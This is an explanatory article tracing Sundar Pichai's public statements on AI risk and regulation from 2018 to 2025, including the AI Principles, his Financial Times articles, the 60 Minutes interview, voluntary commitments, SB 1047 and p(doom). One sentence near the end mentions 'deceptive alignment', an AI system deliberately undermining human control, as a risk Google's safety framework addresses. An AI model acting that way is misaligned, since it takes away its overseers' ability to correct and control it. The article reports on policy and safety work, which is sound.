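# Sundar Pichai's public statements on AI risk, safety and regulation

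## 2018 to 2020: the comparison with fire and the call for regulation

Sundar Pichai is the chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. An engineer born in India, he joined Google in 2004 and became its chief executive in 2015. He took over Alphabet as well on 3 December 2019, when the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, announced that they were stepping away from daily business, as Fortune noted in its first interview with him after the promotion. Since January 2018, Pichai has spoken regularly in public about the risks of AI and how governments should address them.

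Pichai's statements on AI carry unusual weight because of the company he runs. The journalist Kara Swisher remarked in early 2018 that Google employed more AI researchers than anyone else in the world, according to Gizmodo (2018). Pichai can see research that the public has not seen, and any serious AI law would bind his business, so his statements are partly expert testimony and partly the position of an interested party.

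When reading these statements, it matters a good deal who makes a rule and who can enforce it. A law binds every company in its territory, and a regulator or court can punish a breach. A company's own principles bind only that company, and the executives who wrote them can rewrite them, as Google did with its AI Principles in February 2025. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company is not legally required to make and that courts do not enforce. Companies often make such promises in a group or to a government, which makes breaking them more embarrassing, but there is still no penalty.

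In the wider debate about AI, existential risk means the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. A person's p(doom) is their informal estimate of the probability that AI causes such a catastrophe. Pichai's main statements between 2018 and 2020 dealt with more immediate harms, such as lost jobs, weapons, surveillance and faked video.

### More profound than fire

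Pichai made the best known of these statements on 19 January 2018, at a town hall in San Francisco that MSNBC and the technology site Recode were recording for television. He appeared with Susan Wojcicki, then head of YouTube, to discuss the future of work. According to NBC News' *Google, YouTube and the future of the American worker* (2018), he accepted that people had good reason to worry about automation, and said that government would have a role and that workers would need retraining throughout their careers.

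Swisher, one of the two hosts, was not satisfied. The Verge's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai compares impact of AI to electricity and fire* (2018) recounts that she kept returning to jobs, citing radiologists, lawyers and accountants, and complained of Silicon Valley's "shiny happy future". During this exchange, Pichai called AI one of the most important things humanity was working on, "more profound than, I don't know, electricity or fire".

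In the version CNBC (2018) published, Swisher interrupted him to say, "Fire is pretty good." Pichai replied, "Well, it kills people, too." He said people had learned to harness fire but had to overcome its downsides first, and so "AI is really important, but we have to be concerned about it."

Most later retellings keep the boastful comparison with fire but omit the reply, which contains the argument that fire was deadly but worth having because people worked for a long time to control it. On this view, worrying about AI is part of engineering it. Pichai said at the same event, "you have to worry about it otherwise you are not going to solve it."

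The comparison also implies that refusing AI would be a mistake, as refusing fire would have been. Pichai drew that conclusion himself, telling Swisher that countries which pull back from change do badly and that "you have to embrace the change". He mentioned young people dying of cancer and said "we owe it to make progress". He treated the danger as a reason to take care while building AI rather than a possible reason to stop.

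Pichai did not address a weakness in the comparison with fire. People learned to control fire by trial and error, and even a burnt city left survivors who knew more than before. Those who worry about existential risk doubt that AI will allow this kind of learning, since nobody learns from a catastrophe that kills everyone. Later in 2018, in a December interview with The Washington Post that NDTV republished, Pichai himself said the technology industry "just can't build it, and then fix it". This fits badly with the comparison, because humanity more or less dealt with fire that way.

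Five days after the town hall, Pichai repeated the comparison with fire at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, and this time he added a policy proposal. The World Economic Forum's *Artificial intelligence could be our saviour, according to the CEO of Google* (2018) reports that he wanted international cooperation on the scale of the Paris climate agreement and said that "countries need to demilitarize AI". The physicist Stephen Hawking had warned that AI could wipe out mankind, and Elon Musk was campaigning on the same theme. Pichai presented himself as an optimist, though he thought the deeper problems could be solved only through "global multilateral frameworks", a phrase quoted in CNN's *Google CEO* (2018).

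In Davos again on 22 January 2020, Pichai repeated that AI was more profound than fire or electricity. He also repeated his comparison with the climate, saying AI was "no different" because no country or set of countries could secure safety alone. BNN Bloomberg's *Google CEO thinks AI will be more a profound change than fire* (2020) adds that he again held up the Paris accord as the model and called existing American and European frameworks a "great start". Pichai presumably admired the accord because it involved nearly every government, but it is a weak precedent for anyone who wants strict rules, since each country sets its own target and none faces a fine for missing it. When he made the fire comparison again on the CBS programme 60 Minutes, Prakash's *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai says that A.I. could be ‘more profound’* (2023) noted that he had been making it for five years.

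### The AI Principles of June 2018

The call to demilitarise AI soon caused trouble inside Google, which was working for the US Defense Department on Project Maven, a project that used AI to analyse drone footage. Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* that thousands of employees signed a petition in April 2018 asking Pichai to cancel the partnership, and that dozens resigned in May. Pichai had started work on a set of guidelines with Page, Brin and other senior executives when the protests began. He hoped the guidelines would stand the test of time, according to 9to5Google's *Google’s AI principles focus on social benefits & accountability* (2018).

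Google published the AI Principles on 7 June 2018. They set out seven objectives that most companies could adopt without changing their practices much: AI should benefit society, avoid unfair bias, be tested for safety, be accountable to people, respect privacy and meet high scientific standards, and Google should make it available only for uses that fit the other six.

The part with teeth, if any part had them, was a further list of four applications that Google "will not pursue":

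- Technologies likely to cause overall harm.
- Weapons, and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury.
- Surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms".
- Technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights.

These entries differ a lot in strength. The one on overall harm lets Google go ahead with a risky project if the company believes that the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks". The surveillance entry depends on norms that the document does not list. The pledge on weapons is the firmest, since an outsider could check it against a product, but even that depends heavily on the meaning of "principal". The text leaves open whether software that picks out vehicles in drone footage is a weapon or an aid to people who may later fire one. Google settled the immediate dispute separately,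 by announcing that it would not renew the Maven contract.

The pledge also allowed Google to work with armed forces. The same post says that Google will keep working with governments and the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare and search and rescue, and will look for more such work. Google called the principles "concrete standards" that would govern its business decisions, while Kelleher's headline called the pledge vague. Google's description is fair for the weapons clause and Kelleher's is fair for the surveillance clause, though only Google could find itself in breach of either.

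In December 2018, after lawmakers had questioned him in Congress, Pichai told The Washington Post that fears about harmful uses of AI were "very legitimate" and that companies had to make sure AI with "agency of its own" did not harm humankind. This was the closest he came in these years to the concerns of Musk and Hawking. But he also said that it was hard to regulate a technology in its early days, and added, "I do think companies should self-regulate". He cited genetics as a precedent, because biologists had set many of the limits in that field themselves.

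### The Financial Times article

Thirteen months later, Pichai's emphasis had moved to regulation. In *Why Google thinks we need to regulate AI*, a Financial Times opinion article dated 19 January, Pichai (2020) wrote that there was "no question in my mind" that AI needed regulation, adding that it "is too important not to" be regulated.

Pichai began with the telephone, refrigerator and television that had changed his family's life in India. He then described three recent uses of AI at Alphabet: a model that helps doctors find breast cancer in mammograms, faster local rain forecasts, and a trial with Lufthansa to reduce flight delays. He repeated the argument he had made about fire, using more recent examples of technologies that had brought both benefits and harm. The internal combustion engine let people travel but caused more accidents, and the internet spread both information and misinformation.

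Pichai named two harms from AI itself. One was deepfakes, which are video or audio faked or altered with AI. The other was "nefarious uses of facial recognition", the software that identifies people from images of their faces. He did not mention extinction. He also left out jobs, a main topic of the town hall, and weapons, the subject of the firmest pledge of 2018.

Pichai next claimed that companies "cannot just build promising new technology and let market forces decide" how people use it. He gave no reason, but his examples suggest one: competition for customers does little to protect people who are not customers, such as a person humiliated by a deepfake or a passer-by whose face is scanned by a camera. This was a real concession from the head of a trillion-dollar company, and it went beyond what he had told The Washington Post.

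After declaring in the article that AI needs regulation, Pichai oddly responded to that need with Google's rules for itself, writing "That's why in 2018, Google published our own AI principles". He conceded that principles on paper are "meaningless", described the fairness tests and human-rights assessments that Google had added, and urged other companies to adopt similar rules. He turned to the state only after this, writing that government regulation "will also play an important role".

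On what that role should be, he made four suggestions:

- **Existing law.** Lawmakers "don't have to start from scratch", because rules such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, can serve as a foundation.
- **Rules by sector.** Regulation should give broad guidance and leave the details to each field, an approach known as sectoral regulation. For medical devices such as AI-assisted heart monitors, Pichai thought existing frameworks a good starting point. Self-driving vehicles would need new rules.
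- **Proportion.** Regulators should weigh potential harms, especially in high-risk areas, against "social opportunities".
- **International alignment.** Global standards would work only if governments lined up their rules, and for that they needed to agree on core values.

Pichai closed by offering regulators Google's expertise and tools. He wrote that AI could improve billions of lives and that "the biggest risk may be failing to do so".

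### Brussels and the "waiting period"

On 20 January, the day after the date on the article, Pichai gave a twenty-minute keynote in Brussels at an event of the think tank Bruegel and then took questions from its director, Guntram Wolff. The programme is in Bruegel's *Partnering with Europe on responsible AI* (2020). The European Commission was weeks away from publishing its plans for AI. *‘A.I. needs to be regulated’* (Drozdiak, 2020) reports that an early draft included binding requirements for developers in "high-risk sectors" such as healthcare and transport. Pichai was also due to meet Margrethe Vestager, the commissioner who had fined Google more than 8 billion euros in competition cases and now also oversaw digital policy.

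Most of the speech followed the article. Pichai also asked for companies to have a say in the rules, telling the audience that "going it alone won't work for anyone", as AFP reported in Malay Mail (2020).

Pichai's remarks on facial recognition made the news. A Commission paper seen by Reuters proposed barring the technology from public places for up to five years while officials looked for ways to stop abuses. The Japan Times (2020) ran the Reuters report under a headline that Alphabet's chief backed a temporary ban, but his quoted words are more tentative. Pichai said that governments should tackle the matter "sooner rather than later" and provide a framework for it. He said that action could be immediate, "but maybe there's a waiting period" before people give real thought to how the technology is used. He added that it was "up to governments to chart the course".

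So Pichai was open to a pause and, by the reporter's account, cited the risk of nefarious use as a reason for one. In the words Reuters quoted, he did not endorse a pause of five years or any other length. The ACLU, the American civil liberties group, nonetheless praised him for backing "a five-year ban" and urged the United States to halt police use of the technology as well.

Still, Pichai's position differed from that of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who was in Brussels the same day and opposed a ban outright. Smith said facial recognition helped charities find missing children, and compared a ban to using a meat cleaver where a scalpel would do. Google had less to lose from a pause. It had said the month before that its cloud division was not offering general-purpose facial recognition while it worked out policies and technical safeguards.

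### The case against the article

Few commentators took the call for regulation at face value. The Associated Press wrote that Pichai made no specific proposals and may have been hoping to head off a broad European crackdown, in a report that PBS ran as *Google CEO calls for regulation of artificial intelligence* (2020). A Washington Post analysis, which The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *Google’s Sundar Pichai is the latest tech titan to embrace regulation* (2020), described him as the latest executive, after Tim Cook of Apple and Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, to accept that rules were coming and want to shape them. The harshest, The Next Web's *Sundar Pichai offers a cryptic warning against over-regulating AI* (2020), argued that the call for regulation was really a warning against it, and that Pichai wanted governments to regulate his competitors' AI and leave his alone.

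In the article, Pichai named the GDPR, pointed to the rules on medical devices, and asked for new legislation on self-driving vehicles, so the complaint that it names no specific law is only half right. He did not propose specific provisions, such as a duty on developers, a forbidden use, a penalty or an agency to enforce the law. He wrote that good frameworks "will consider" safety, explainability, fairness and accountability, but a law can consider all four while requiring very little.

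The Verge's *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai says there is ‘no question’* (2020) judged that Pichai's approach "might not see many significant controls placed on AI", and the wording of Pichai's article mostly supports this. Google's own 2018 principles required benefits to *substantially* outweigh risks where there was a material risk of harm. In the article, Pichai asks governments only to balance the two, which is a weaker standard. In the last paragraph he gives the benefits further weight by naming missed benefits as perhaps the biggest risk of all. In Brussels he said that proportion mattered especially in areas of "high risk and high value", which were the same areas where the Commission's draft proposed binding duties.

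The GDPR is the best evidence on the other side. It is a strict law, and someone who wanted no real regulation would hardly recommend it as a foundation. (Google already had to obey it, so the recommendation was cheap.)

The text of Pichai's article gives less support to the charge that he wanted rules only for his rivals. He asked for new law only on self-driving cars, and Alphabet's subsidiary Waymo was already running a commercial ride service in Phoenix. Alphabet also had units working on medical AI, as 9to5Google's *Alphabet and Google CEO Sundar Pichai calls for AI regulation* (2020) observed. Rules in either field would have applied to his own company. The critics have a stronger point on facial recognition. The Verge asked why, if Google thought the technology too dangerous to sell, Pichai did not call for a law to stop Amazon and others from selling it. There is no answer in the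 article, and his remark the next day about a waiting period, which he qualified with "maybe", was only a partial one.

Some commentators questioned Pichai's motives. John Battelle (2020), in *Sundar Pichai in the FT*, noted that Pichai had published behind a paywall on an American public holiday, a choice better suited to reaching Wall Street and Europe's powerful than the public. The South China Morning Post's *Tech CEOs in Davos dodge issues by warning audiences about AI* (2020) summarized the industry's new message as a request to worry about AI rather than about tech companies. Motive is hard to prove, and a self-interested proposal can still be a good one, but the article's silence on recommendation systems fits this reading. Google's AI was already choosing what people saw on YouTube, and Congress had questioned Pichai about conspiracy videos there in December 2018, yet the article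 presents misinformation as a fault of the internet.

Of Pichai's requests, international alignment was the one governments were least likely to grant. The Trump administration had just told federal agencies to avoid "overreach" and to weigh costs against benefits, while the EU was considering a ban of several years on one use of AI. The National reported this divergence alongside Pichai's appeal. Complying with different laws in each country is expensive for a global company, so he had good reason to want a single standard. That standard could have meant American companies meeting European rules, or Europe settling for American ones. Pichai praised the GDPR but also used the administration's language of costs and benefits, and he did not say which outcome he would prefer.

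## 2023 and 2024: the 60 Minutes interview and the first voluntary commitments

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the chatbot drew millions of users within weeks. Google researchers had invented the transformer, the design ChatGPT runs on, but Google had kept its own chatbot, LaMDA, mostly in-house. In February 2023, Google announced a public rival, Bard. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after people noticed a factual error in Bard's first advertisement. Google opened Bard to the public in March.

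Pichai denied that the release was a panic. In Hard Fork's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT* (2023), a New York Times technology podcast episode dated 31 March, hosts Kevin Roose and Casey Newton asked him about reports of a "code red" inside Google. He said he had not issued one, though he had told teams to move with urgency and others might have used the phrase in emails. Bard ran on one of Google's smaller models, which he compared to "a souped-up Civic" in a race against more powerful cars. He wanted to be sure Google could handle a stronger model before releasing it. This was real restraint, but it was brief, since he added that an upgrade might arrive by the time the episode went out.

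### The letter asking for a pause

That same week, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, had released an open letter on AI. More than 1,000 technology leaders and researchers signed it, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. According to *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development after experts warn* (Mollman, 2023), the letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories could not quickly agree to pause, the letter called for governments to impose a moratorium. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules.

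Pichai told Hard Fork that there was "merit to be concerned" and that the spirit of the letter was good, but that he could not see how a pause would work. Roose suggested that he could email his engineers to order one. Pichai asked what that would achieve if other companies carried on, and said "there is no way to do this effectively without getting governments involved".

The objection is partly sound. If Google alone had stopped, its competitors would have gained six months and the world might have been no safer. But the letter called for all AI labs to pause, and for governments to step in if they did not. Pichai said that only governments could make a pause work, but he did not ask them for one.

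He also returned to genetics, the precedent he had cited in 2018. In the 1970s, he said, leading biologists met at Asilomar in California and began working out voluntary rules for recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from different organisms. But the precedent weakens his argument, because the field had already paused without a law. In 1974, before the meeting, many of the same scientists called for a voluntary halt to the riskiest experiments, and researchers largely kept to it until they met. The biologists were mostly academics on public grants, though, with no share price to defend, and a pause would be harder to maintain among companies competing for customers.

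Newton asked Pichai to name one useful rule that lawmakers could pass within six months. Pichai said he would start with privacy law, then build on existing regulation in fields such as healthcare. He thought it made some sense for companies to be open about what they were building. He was wary of anything more specific, because the technology was moving so fast that "being very opinionated early on" was difficult.

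Roose then asked how likely advanced AI was to destroy humanity. Pichai gave no number, but said "There is a spectrum of possibilities" and that human destruction was one of them. He thought it almost did not matter whether a system counted as AGI, the usual name for AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, because very capable systems could do serious harm either way. He was hopeful because so many people were worried. He also repeated his comparison with climate change, reasoning that a danger to everyone would eventually make people act together. However, climate change has affected everyone for decades, and countries have been slow to act on it.

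### The 60 Minutes interview

On 16 April 2023 Pichai reached a much larger audience through the CBS programme 60 Minutes. Fordyce and Murray (2023), in *CEO Sundar Pichai uses Google's PR offensive to highlight Bard's flaws*, treated the appearance as part of an unusually frank publicity campaign. The transcript, CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*, mixes Pichai's answers with narration by the correspondent Scott Pelley and answers from other Google executives, including James Manyika, a senior vice president. Several lines that people later credited to Pichai came from Pelley or the other executives.

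Pelley asked whether society was ready for what was coming. Pichai felt that it was not, because institutions adapt more slowly than the technology changes and "there seems to be a mismatch". But he was optimistic because, compared with any earlier technology, he had "seen more people worried about it earlier in its life cycle". He had said much the same on Hard Fork, where Roose pointed out that it was odd to be reassured by other people's alarm. Pichai returned to his 2018 argument that people have to worry about a problem to solve it. Worry may well be necessary, but it will reduce the mismatch he described only if it leads institutions to move faster.

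Pichai said that AI would make the problem of disinformation "much bigger". He said anyone would soon be able to make a realistic video of him or Pelley saying something neither had said, and that this could "cause a lot of harm" on a societal scale. He had also warned about deepfakes in 2020, but by the time of this interview Google had its own product in the same family of technology.

Pichai's own comments about jobs were mostly cheerful. He said AI would affect "every product across every company", and that in five to ten years a radiologist would have an AI collaborator to sort the day's cases by urgency and flag anything the doctor had missed. The gloomier comments came from others. Manyika said some occupations would decline and more than two-thirds of jobs would change in definition without disappearing. Pelley said in narration that Pichai had named "knowledge workers" as the people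 whose jobs AI would disrupt, and listed writers, accountants, architects and software engineers.

In the exchange that drew the most comment, Pichai said that people in the field call part of these systems a "black box", because "you can't quite tell why it said this, or why it got wrong". Pelley asked why, in that case, Google had turned the system loose on society. Pichai answered, "I don't think we fully understand how a human mind works either."

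Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, called this reply a "rhetorical sleight of hand", according to AIwire's *Sundar Pichai Interview Stokes Debate on True Capabilities of AI Chatbots* (2023). Her point is a good one, because Pelley had asked about a company's decision to release a product, and human minds are not products. Pichai's reply does show that people can live with minds they cannot explain, but people have long experience of one another, and the law holds them responsible for what they do. Drugs would have been a better comparison. Doctors prescribe some whose workings nobody fully understands, but only after trials that a regulator has examined, and Bard had been through no such outside trial.

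Pichai also defended the release by saying that a limited experiment let society get used to the technology and gave Google feedback for building better safeguards. He said Google was holding back more advanced versions for further testing. Less than a month later, on 10 May, Google moved Bard to a new model, PaLM 2, and opened the chatbot to more than 180 countries and territories.

The most quoted line on who should write the rules came from Pelley, not Pichai. Pelley said in summary that society needed regulations for the economy, laws to punish abuse, and treaties among nations to make AI safe. Pichai may have said something similar off camera. On camera, he spoke about alignment, the problem of building AI systems that act in line with human values. He said the work needed social scientists, ethicists and philosophers as well as engineers, and that society had to settle these questions: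 "It's not for a company to decide." He did not say which body should decide, or what Google should hold back until the decision was made.

### Whether a model taught itself Bengali

The programme also contained a plain error. Pelley told viewers that some AI systems were teaching themselves skills nobody expected, and cited a Google program that had "adapted, on its own" to the language of Bangladesh, "which it was not trained to know". Manyika then said that after a very small amount of prompting in Bengali, the model "can now translate all of Bengali". CBS next cut to Pichai's remark about the black box, which made the remark sound like a comment on the Bengali example, although Pichai did not mention Bengali in the broadcast.

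A CBS spokesperson told The Daily Beast that the program was PaLM, a large language model that Google had introduced in 2022. Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's AI ethics team until the company fired her, pointed out that Google's paper on PaLM listed Bengali in the training data. BuzzFeed News reported that Bengali made up only 0.026% of that data, but PaLM was trained on 780 billion tokens, or fragments of words. The Daily Beast put the Bengali portion at about 194 million tokens, enough to fill hundreds of books. Mitchell said a prompt in Bengali drew out what the model had already learned.

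Google spokesman Jason Post told BuzzFeed News that the company had never said PaLM wasn't trained on Bengali. He said Google had trained the model to complete sentences in many languages, but not to translate between them or answer questions, and that it had picked up those abilities by itself. This claim is narrower than Pelley's and easier to defend, because a model could be trained on a lot of text in two languages without ever seeing one translated into the other.

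But Pichai had made that stronger claim a year earlier. In his keynote at Google's developer conference, he showed PaLM answering questions in Bengali and said it "has never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English" (Pichai, 2022). *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023), a May 2023 paper by researchers who included Google staff, found 43,046 Bengali-English sentence pairs in PaLM's training data. The researchers searched for passages that mixed English with another language, then used software to match sentences with the same meaning. Automatic matching makes mistakes, especially in languages with less text online, but it would have to be wrong nearly every time for Pichai's claim to hold. He probably spoke in good faith, since nobody had put the translations there on purpose.

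In the same paper's tests, PaLM produced Bengali only about two-thirds of the time when asked to translate English sentences into it with a standard prompt and no examples. With five examples in the prompt, it always produced Bengali. So Manyika was right that a little prompting made a large difference. His phrase "all of Bengali" is less well supported. On a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with a human translation, the prompted model scored 47 for Bengali and 71 for French, although scores in different languages are only roughly comparable.

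It is still uncertain whether PaLM needed those stray translations. When Briakou and colleagues trained much smaller models without them, translation from languages such as French and German got markedly worse. For Bengali and other languages with little data, the small models could hardly translate with or without them, and the researchers did not retrain the full-sized PaLM.

Bender told BuzzFeed News that talk of mysterious "emergent" abilities "makes it harder to create appropriate regulation", because it moves responsibility from the company to the machine. Pichai's general statement about the black box was fair, since engineers could not trace most of what such a model did. But the Bengali story was a bad example, because Google's own documentation contained an ordinary explanation.

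### The May 2023 article and the European pact

Pichai published another article in the Financial Times on 23 May 2023, headed "Building AI responsibly is the only race that really matters". Business Insider's *Google's CEO Sundar Pichai says AI is 'too important not to regulate'* (2023) confirms the date. Pichai had told Hard Fork that the word "race" sometimes worried him, but in this article he used it to describe building AI responsibly.

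In the article, Pichai expanded his 2020 line, writing that AI was "too important not to regulate, and too important not to regulate well". Much of the rest also came from 2020, including his calls to balance harm against innovation, use existing law and cooperate internationally. In places he asked for less than before. In 2020 he had named the GDPR as a foundation and said that self-driving cars needed new rules. In 2023 he named no law, not even the EU's AI Act, which legislators were negotiating as he wrote. He had earlier appealed for worldwide standards, but now called for the United States and Europe to write "robust, pro-innovation frameworks" together.

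He was more specific about Google's own conduct. The company had built a tool that dubs a speaker into another language and alters the lip movements to match, but it allowed only approved partners to use it because forgers could use it too. Google had also promised ways to identify content generated by its AI. These measures are useful against the fake video he had described on CBS, but Google could drop either one at any time.

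The next day he was in Brussels to meet European commissioners, including Thierry Breton, the internal market commissioner. At the time, it seemed the AI Act, which puts the heaviest duties on the riskiest AI systems, might not apply in full for another three years. Breton announced that he and Pichai had agreed they could not afford to wait and would work with other developers on a voluntary "AI Pact" in the meantime. He mentioned labels for AI systems as one possibility. Liboreiro (2023) noted in *'We can't afford to wait'* that the details were unclear and that a voluntary pact would have limited force. The account of the agreement is Breton's, and Google did not immediately answer Liboreiro's request for comment. According to PYMNTS, Breton also said that Pichai had committed to complying with all EU rules, which the law would require anyway.

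Pichai's tone was more accommodating than that of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said the same day that his company might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act. But the pact's stated purpose soon narrowed. In May, Breton had spoken to a parliamentary committee of giving people "some elements of protection" early. By June, *Artificial intelligence* (Breton, 2023) described the pact as a way to "inform and raise awareness" of the principles behind the law. Google and more than 100 other companies signed it in September 2024. The AI Act had entered into force by then, but most of its duties did not yet apply.

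### The extinction statement and the White House commitments

On 30 May 2023, six days after the Brussels meeting, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Pichai is not among the signatories, but Altman is, as are Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind.

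The absence of Pichai's signature is weak evidence that he disagreed with the statement. The heads of Microsoft and Meta did not sign either, and Pichai had already conceded on Hard Fork that human destruction was possible. Still, the one-sentence statement did not call for a pause or a particular law, so the practical objections he had raised to the March letter did not apply to it. Hassabis's signature shows that a senior Google executive could endorse the statement, but not that Pichai agreed with it.

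Google's next promises came from the company. On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments by Google, Amazon, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, represented it at the event. The companies promised to:

- test models before release, partly with outside experts, for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks;
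- share information about risks with one another and with governments;
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft;
- make it easy for outsiders to find and report flaws;
- develop watermarks or similar ways for people to recognise AI-generated sound and images;
- publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and how people should use them;
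- give priority to research on the risks to society, including bias and threats to privacy;
- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The first six commitments would have been a respectable start to a law, but as promises they had large gaps. Most applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so they did not cover Bard as it stood. The text set no deadlines or minimum standard for testing, and it did not require a company to withhold a model that tested badly. Outsiders could check whether Google had published a report, but could hardly check how well it protected its model weights.

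The document itself was not enforceable. But the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive the public, so a flagrant breach might have carried some legal risk. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety-test results to the government. President Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

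### California's SB 1047

California came closer to a lasting law with SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than a set amount of computing power. It would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose breach of these rules led to a catastrophe, such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage.

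Google opposed SB 1047 and wrote to Wiener with its concerns. This was the company's position rather than a statement by Pichai, though it fits what he had been saying. He wanted regulators to look at each use of AI, while the bill regulated the model itself, whatever people used it for. Governor Gavin Newsom gave a similar reason when he vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting. Google thanked Newsom for the veto.

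The bill's supporters answered the argument about uses by saying that a hospital regulator can check an AI system that reads scans, but no sectoral regulator is responsible for a general model that could help someone build a weapon, and the developer is best placed to test for that. The industry was also divided. Musk backed the bill, Anthropic judged that the amended version's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies, some of them at Google DeepMind, urged Newsom to sign it.

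A company can sensibly prefer one national law to fifty state laws, and can object to a bill's liability rules without objecting to safety tests. But SB 1047 would have made some of the promises Google gave at the White House fourteen months earlier legally binding, and Congress had no comparable bill close to passing in 2024.

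## 2025: p(doom), the risk of missing out and objections to state laws

By early 2025, many political and business leaders were talking less about the dangers of AI and more about its benefits. The change was clear at the AI Action Summit in Paris, the third in a series of international meetings that began in Britain in 2023 with a focus on safety. Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) named Pichai among the technology leaders who called for faster progress in their speeches.

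Google published the prepared text of Pichai's 10 February speech as *The AI Action Summit* (Pichai, 2025). Most of it describes benefits of AI, such as flood forecasts for areas where 700 million people live and a plan for six million free eye screenings in India and Thailand. Near the end he said, "The biggest risk could be missing out."

His 2020 Financial Times article had ended with nearly the same thought, that the biggest risk might be failing to improve lives with AI. At Davos that week, he described the risk as "failing to work on it and make more progress", in the version the World Economic Forum (2020) published.

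In 2020, Pichai had used the line at the end of an article that called for regulation, just before a sentence about developing AI responsibly. In Paris in 2025, he used it to introduce an argument that people worry too much, although in 2018 he had defended worry as necessary. Every generation fears that new technology will make its children's lives worse, he said, and "it's almost always the opposite". He said he had learned mathematics with logarithmic tables and felt uneasy watching his children use smartphones, but they had "turned out just fine". He asked his listeners not to let a "bias for the present" get in the way.

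There is a serious argument behind the line about missing out. If the eye screenings start a year late, some people who could have kept their sight will go blind. But Pichai called this the *biggest* risk without comparing it with the others he listed, which were factual errors, deepfakes, effects on work, energy use and unequal access. He may well be right if those are the only other risks. Extinction would change the comparison, because it is permanent and most delays are not. The smartphone example doesn't help here, because smartphones were never likely to kill everyone.

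His advice to governments was more cautious than in 2020. He wanted them to use existing law and fill the gaps rather than write "entirely new laws wholesale". He also wanted them to invest in infrastructure and skills and to make their rules consistent across countries, and said AI could not flourish under "a fragmented regulatory environment". By the end of the year he was making the same complaint about differing state laws in the US.

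### The end of the weapons pledge

On 4 February, six days before the speech, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis announced that Google had rewritten its AI Principles. Their post, *Responsible AI*, reduced the principles to three headings: bold innovation, responsible development, and collaboration. The new version omitted the 2018 list of four applications that Google "will not pursue".

Google kept two of the four entries but softened their language. In 2018 it had promised to go ahead with risky work only where the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, and it now promised to assess whether they did. It also said it would stay consistent with international law and human rights. Google dropped the other two entries, which were its pledges not to build weapons and not to build surveillance technology that violated internationally accepted norms.

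Manyika and Hassabis gave several reasons for a new set of principles. AI had grown from a niche research topic into a technology almost as common as the mobile phone, and governments and standards bodies had written common rules that companies could follow. They also cited a global competition for leadership in AI. They believed that democracies should win it, "guided by core values like freedom, equality, and respect for human rights", and that companies sharing those values should help create AI that "supports national security".

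They did not mention the weapons pledge or explain why Google had removed it. When AFP asked about it, a Google spokesperson pointed to the same post, according to Fortune (2025).

The argument about democracies does give a reason to drop the ban on weapons. Someone who thinks democratic armies should have the best AI can reasonably object when a leading American company refuses to build it. But the argument is a poor reason to drop the ban on surveillance, because that ban covered only surveillance that broke international norms, and respect for freedom and human rights is a reason to keep it.

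Fortune noted that the change came weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration. The timing suggests a possible link, but Google also had commercial reasons to want defence contracts. Pichai had announced the original pledges himself. He did not sign the 2025 post, but as chief executive he was responsible for the decision.

On the same day, Google strengthened its Frontier Safety Framework, a separate set of rules covering severe risks from its most powerful models. The new version addressed "deceptive alignment", the danger that an AI system might deliberately undermine human control. This is close to what people who worry about human extinction fear, but Pichai did not include it when he listed AI's risks in Paris the following week.

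### Pichai's answer on p(doom)

He did discuss that danger in a Lex Fridman Podcast episode dated 5 June 2025. Fridman, a computer scientist, put his own p(doom) at about 10% and asked for Pichai's. Pichai gave no number in either the opening clip or the full exchange, as the podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai* shows.

Pichai drew his argument from running a company. He said a large organisation can achieve almost anything if its people have a reason to work towards the same goal, but "it's very tough to organize all of humanity that way". The opening clip leaves out this admission. He then suggested that if p(doom) were really high, all of humanity would at some point unite to lower it, and so "there is a self-modulating aspect there".

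His next sentence is garbled, and the transcript has two versions of it with opposite meanings. In the clip, Pichai is optimistic, "but that doesn't mean I think the underlying risk is actually pretty high". In the full exchange, he says "I think the underlying risk is actually pretty high", without the words "but that doesn't mean".

The context favours the second reading. Pichai immediately added, "but I have a lot of faith in humanity" rising to meet the moment. That "but" fits an admission that the risk is high much better than a denial. The clip's version is also odd because optimism would not suggest that he thought the risk was high. Most likely he began to say that his optimism did not mean the risk was low, broke off, and started again.

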